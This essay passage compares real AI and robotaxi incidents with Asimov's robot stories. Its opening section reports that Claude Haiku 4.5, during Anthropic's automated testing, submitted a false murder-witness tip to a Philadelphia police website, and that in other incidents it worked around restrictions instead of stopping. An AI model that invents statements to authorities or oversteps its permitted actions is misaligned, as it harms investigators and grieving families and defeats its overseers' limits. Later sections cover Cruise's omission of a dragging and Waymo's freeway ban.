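On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was written as though by someone who had seen a person matching a description. Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

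The model's list of prohibitions did not mention inventing a witness to a murder, and the model lacked, or failed to use, the ordinary understanding that nobody should do this. It did not act out of malice or for gain. Anthropic found other incidents that involved a different fault. In most of them, by the company's account, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

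The tip did little damage. The website marked it as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and stopped the testing process that had produced it. The company told the police on October 7 and published a report on October 9, which said that this and the other incidents had minimal real-world effect. It also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. The police told the public before the report came out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* quotes a spokesman who said they did this to be transparent.

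In their statement, they objected to the false tip on behalf of grieving families and the investigators, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". For seventy-two days Anthropic did not know what its model had done, and for another nine it knew but had not told the police. Only the nine days could count as keeping a secret, and a company might reasonably spend some of them checking the facts. The seventy-two days are more troubling for safety, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The police had not noticed either, although the tip was in their own records. In the stories, by contrast, people at U.S. Robots or on Kaldor's ruling board usually know what they are hiding.

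### Two companies on the road

An accident involving the robotaxi company Cruise is closer to the fictional pattern. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about twenty feet. In its early accounts to the press and officials, Cruise described the collision but left out the dragging.

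Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video, but the DMV disputed this. The company soon halted driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

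If Cruise had been candid from the start, people could have blamed much of the accident on the human driver, who had fled. The omission gave them a reason to doubt anything else the company said about its cars. But concealment was only one of the DMV's complaints, and Cruise might have lost its permit anyway because its car dragged an injured person along the road.

Three years later the same department restricted Waymo, though nobody accused the company of hiding anything. On November 5, 2026, three of its driverless taxis entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely online (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway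 in the state as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that its cars had hit nothing in the construction zones.

Waymo's excellent safety record can make this reaction look like the kind of panic that Asimov made fun of. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82 percent fewer of these crashes, or 841 fewer in total. The calculation is Waymo's own, and it raises the human figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police. But Waymo uses crash reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can check the result. A separate analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars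 Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

But the calculation has little to do with the ban. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. It also counts only crashes, so a taxi that drives through a closed lane where people are working isn't counted if it misses them. In May, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo when it sped through a construction zone with the police behind it. He told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that he had thought they were going to die. The statistics treat the ride as a safe trip because it ended on a residential street with nobody hurt.

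The DMV also had reason to doubt Waymo's repairs. After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused its freeway service, recalled nearly 3,900 cars and made corrections, but in November its cars drove into construction zones again. Waymo had already recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, federal investigators are now asking whether the update from that earlier recall worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it.

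California's response was narrower than that of Asimov's governments, which ban robots from the whole Earth before any robot has hurt anyone. The state barred one company's cars from one kind of road and let them keep carrying passengers in the cities. The DMV has also said what would change its mind, which no opponent of robots in Asimov's stories does. But these decisions came from officials, who may be calmer than the people who watched the video.

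The three cases differ too much to show how much worse it is to conceal a failure than to have one. Cruise's car badly injured a woman, Waymo's cars kept repeating a mistake, and Anthropic's model did little more than send a tip that landed in a spam folder. But in each case, somebody outside the company cared about more than the original harm. The Philadelphia police complained about the delay as well as the tip, and the DMV was concerned about Cruise's honesty and Waymo's failed corrections.

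Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in 2025 that society would accept a death caused by one of the company's cars as long as companies were transparent about safety. Susan Calvin gave U.S. Robots similar advice after Lenny broke a man's arm. The freeway ban does not test Mawakana's prediction, because nobody died, but it does show that publishing a good safety record is not always enough. The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can recognize a closed lane and a police roadblock, and the company was still working on the closed-lane repair when it filed its recall for that problem on November 19.
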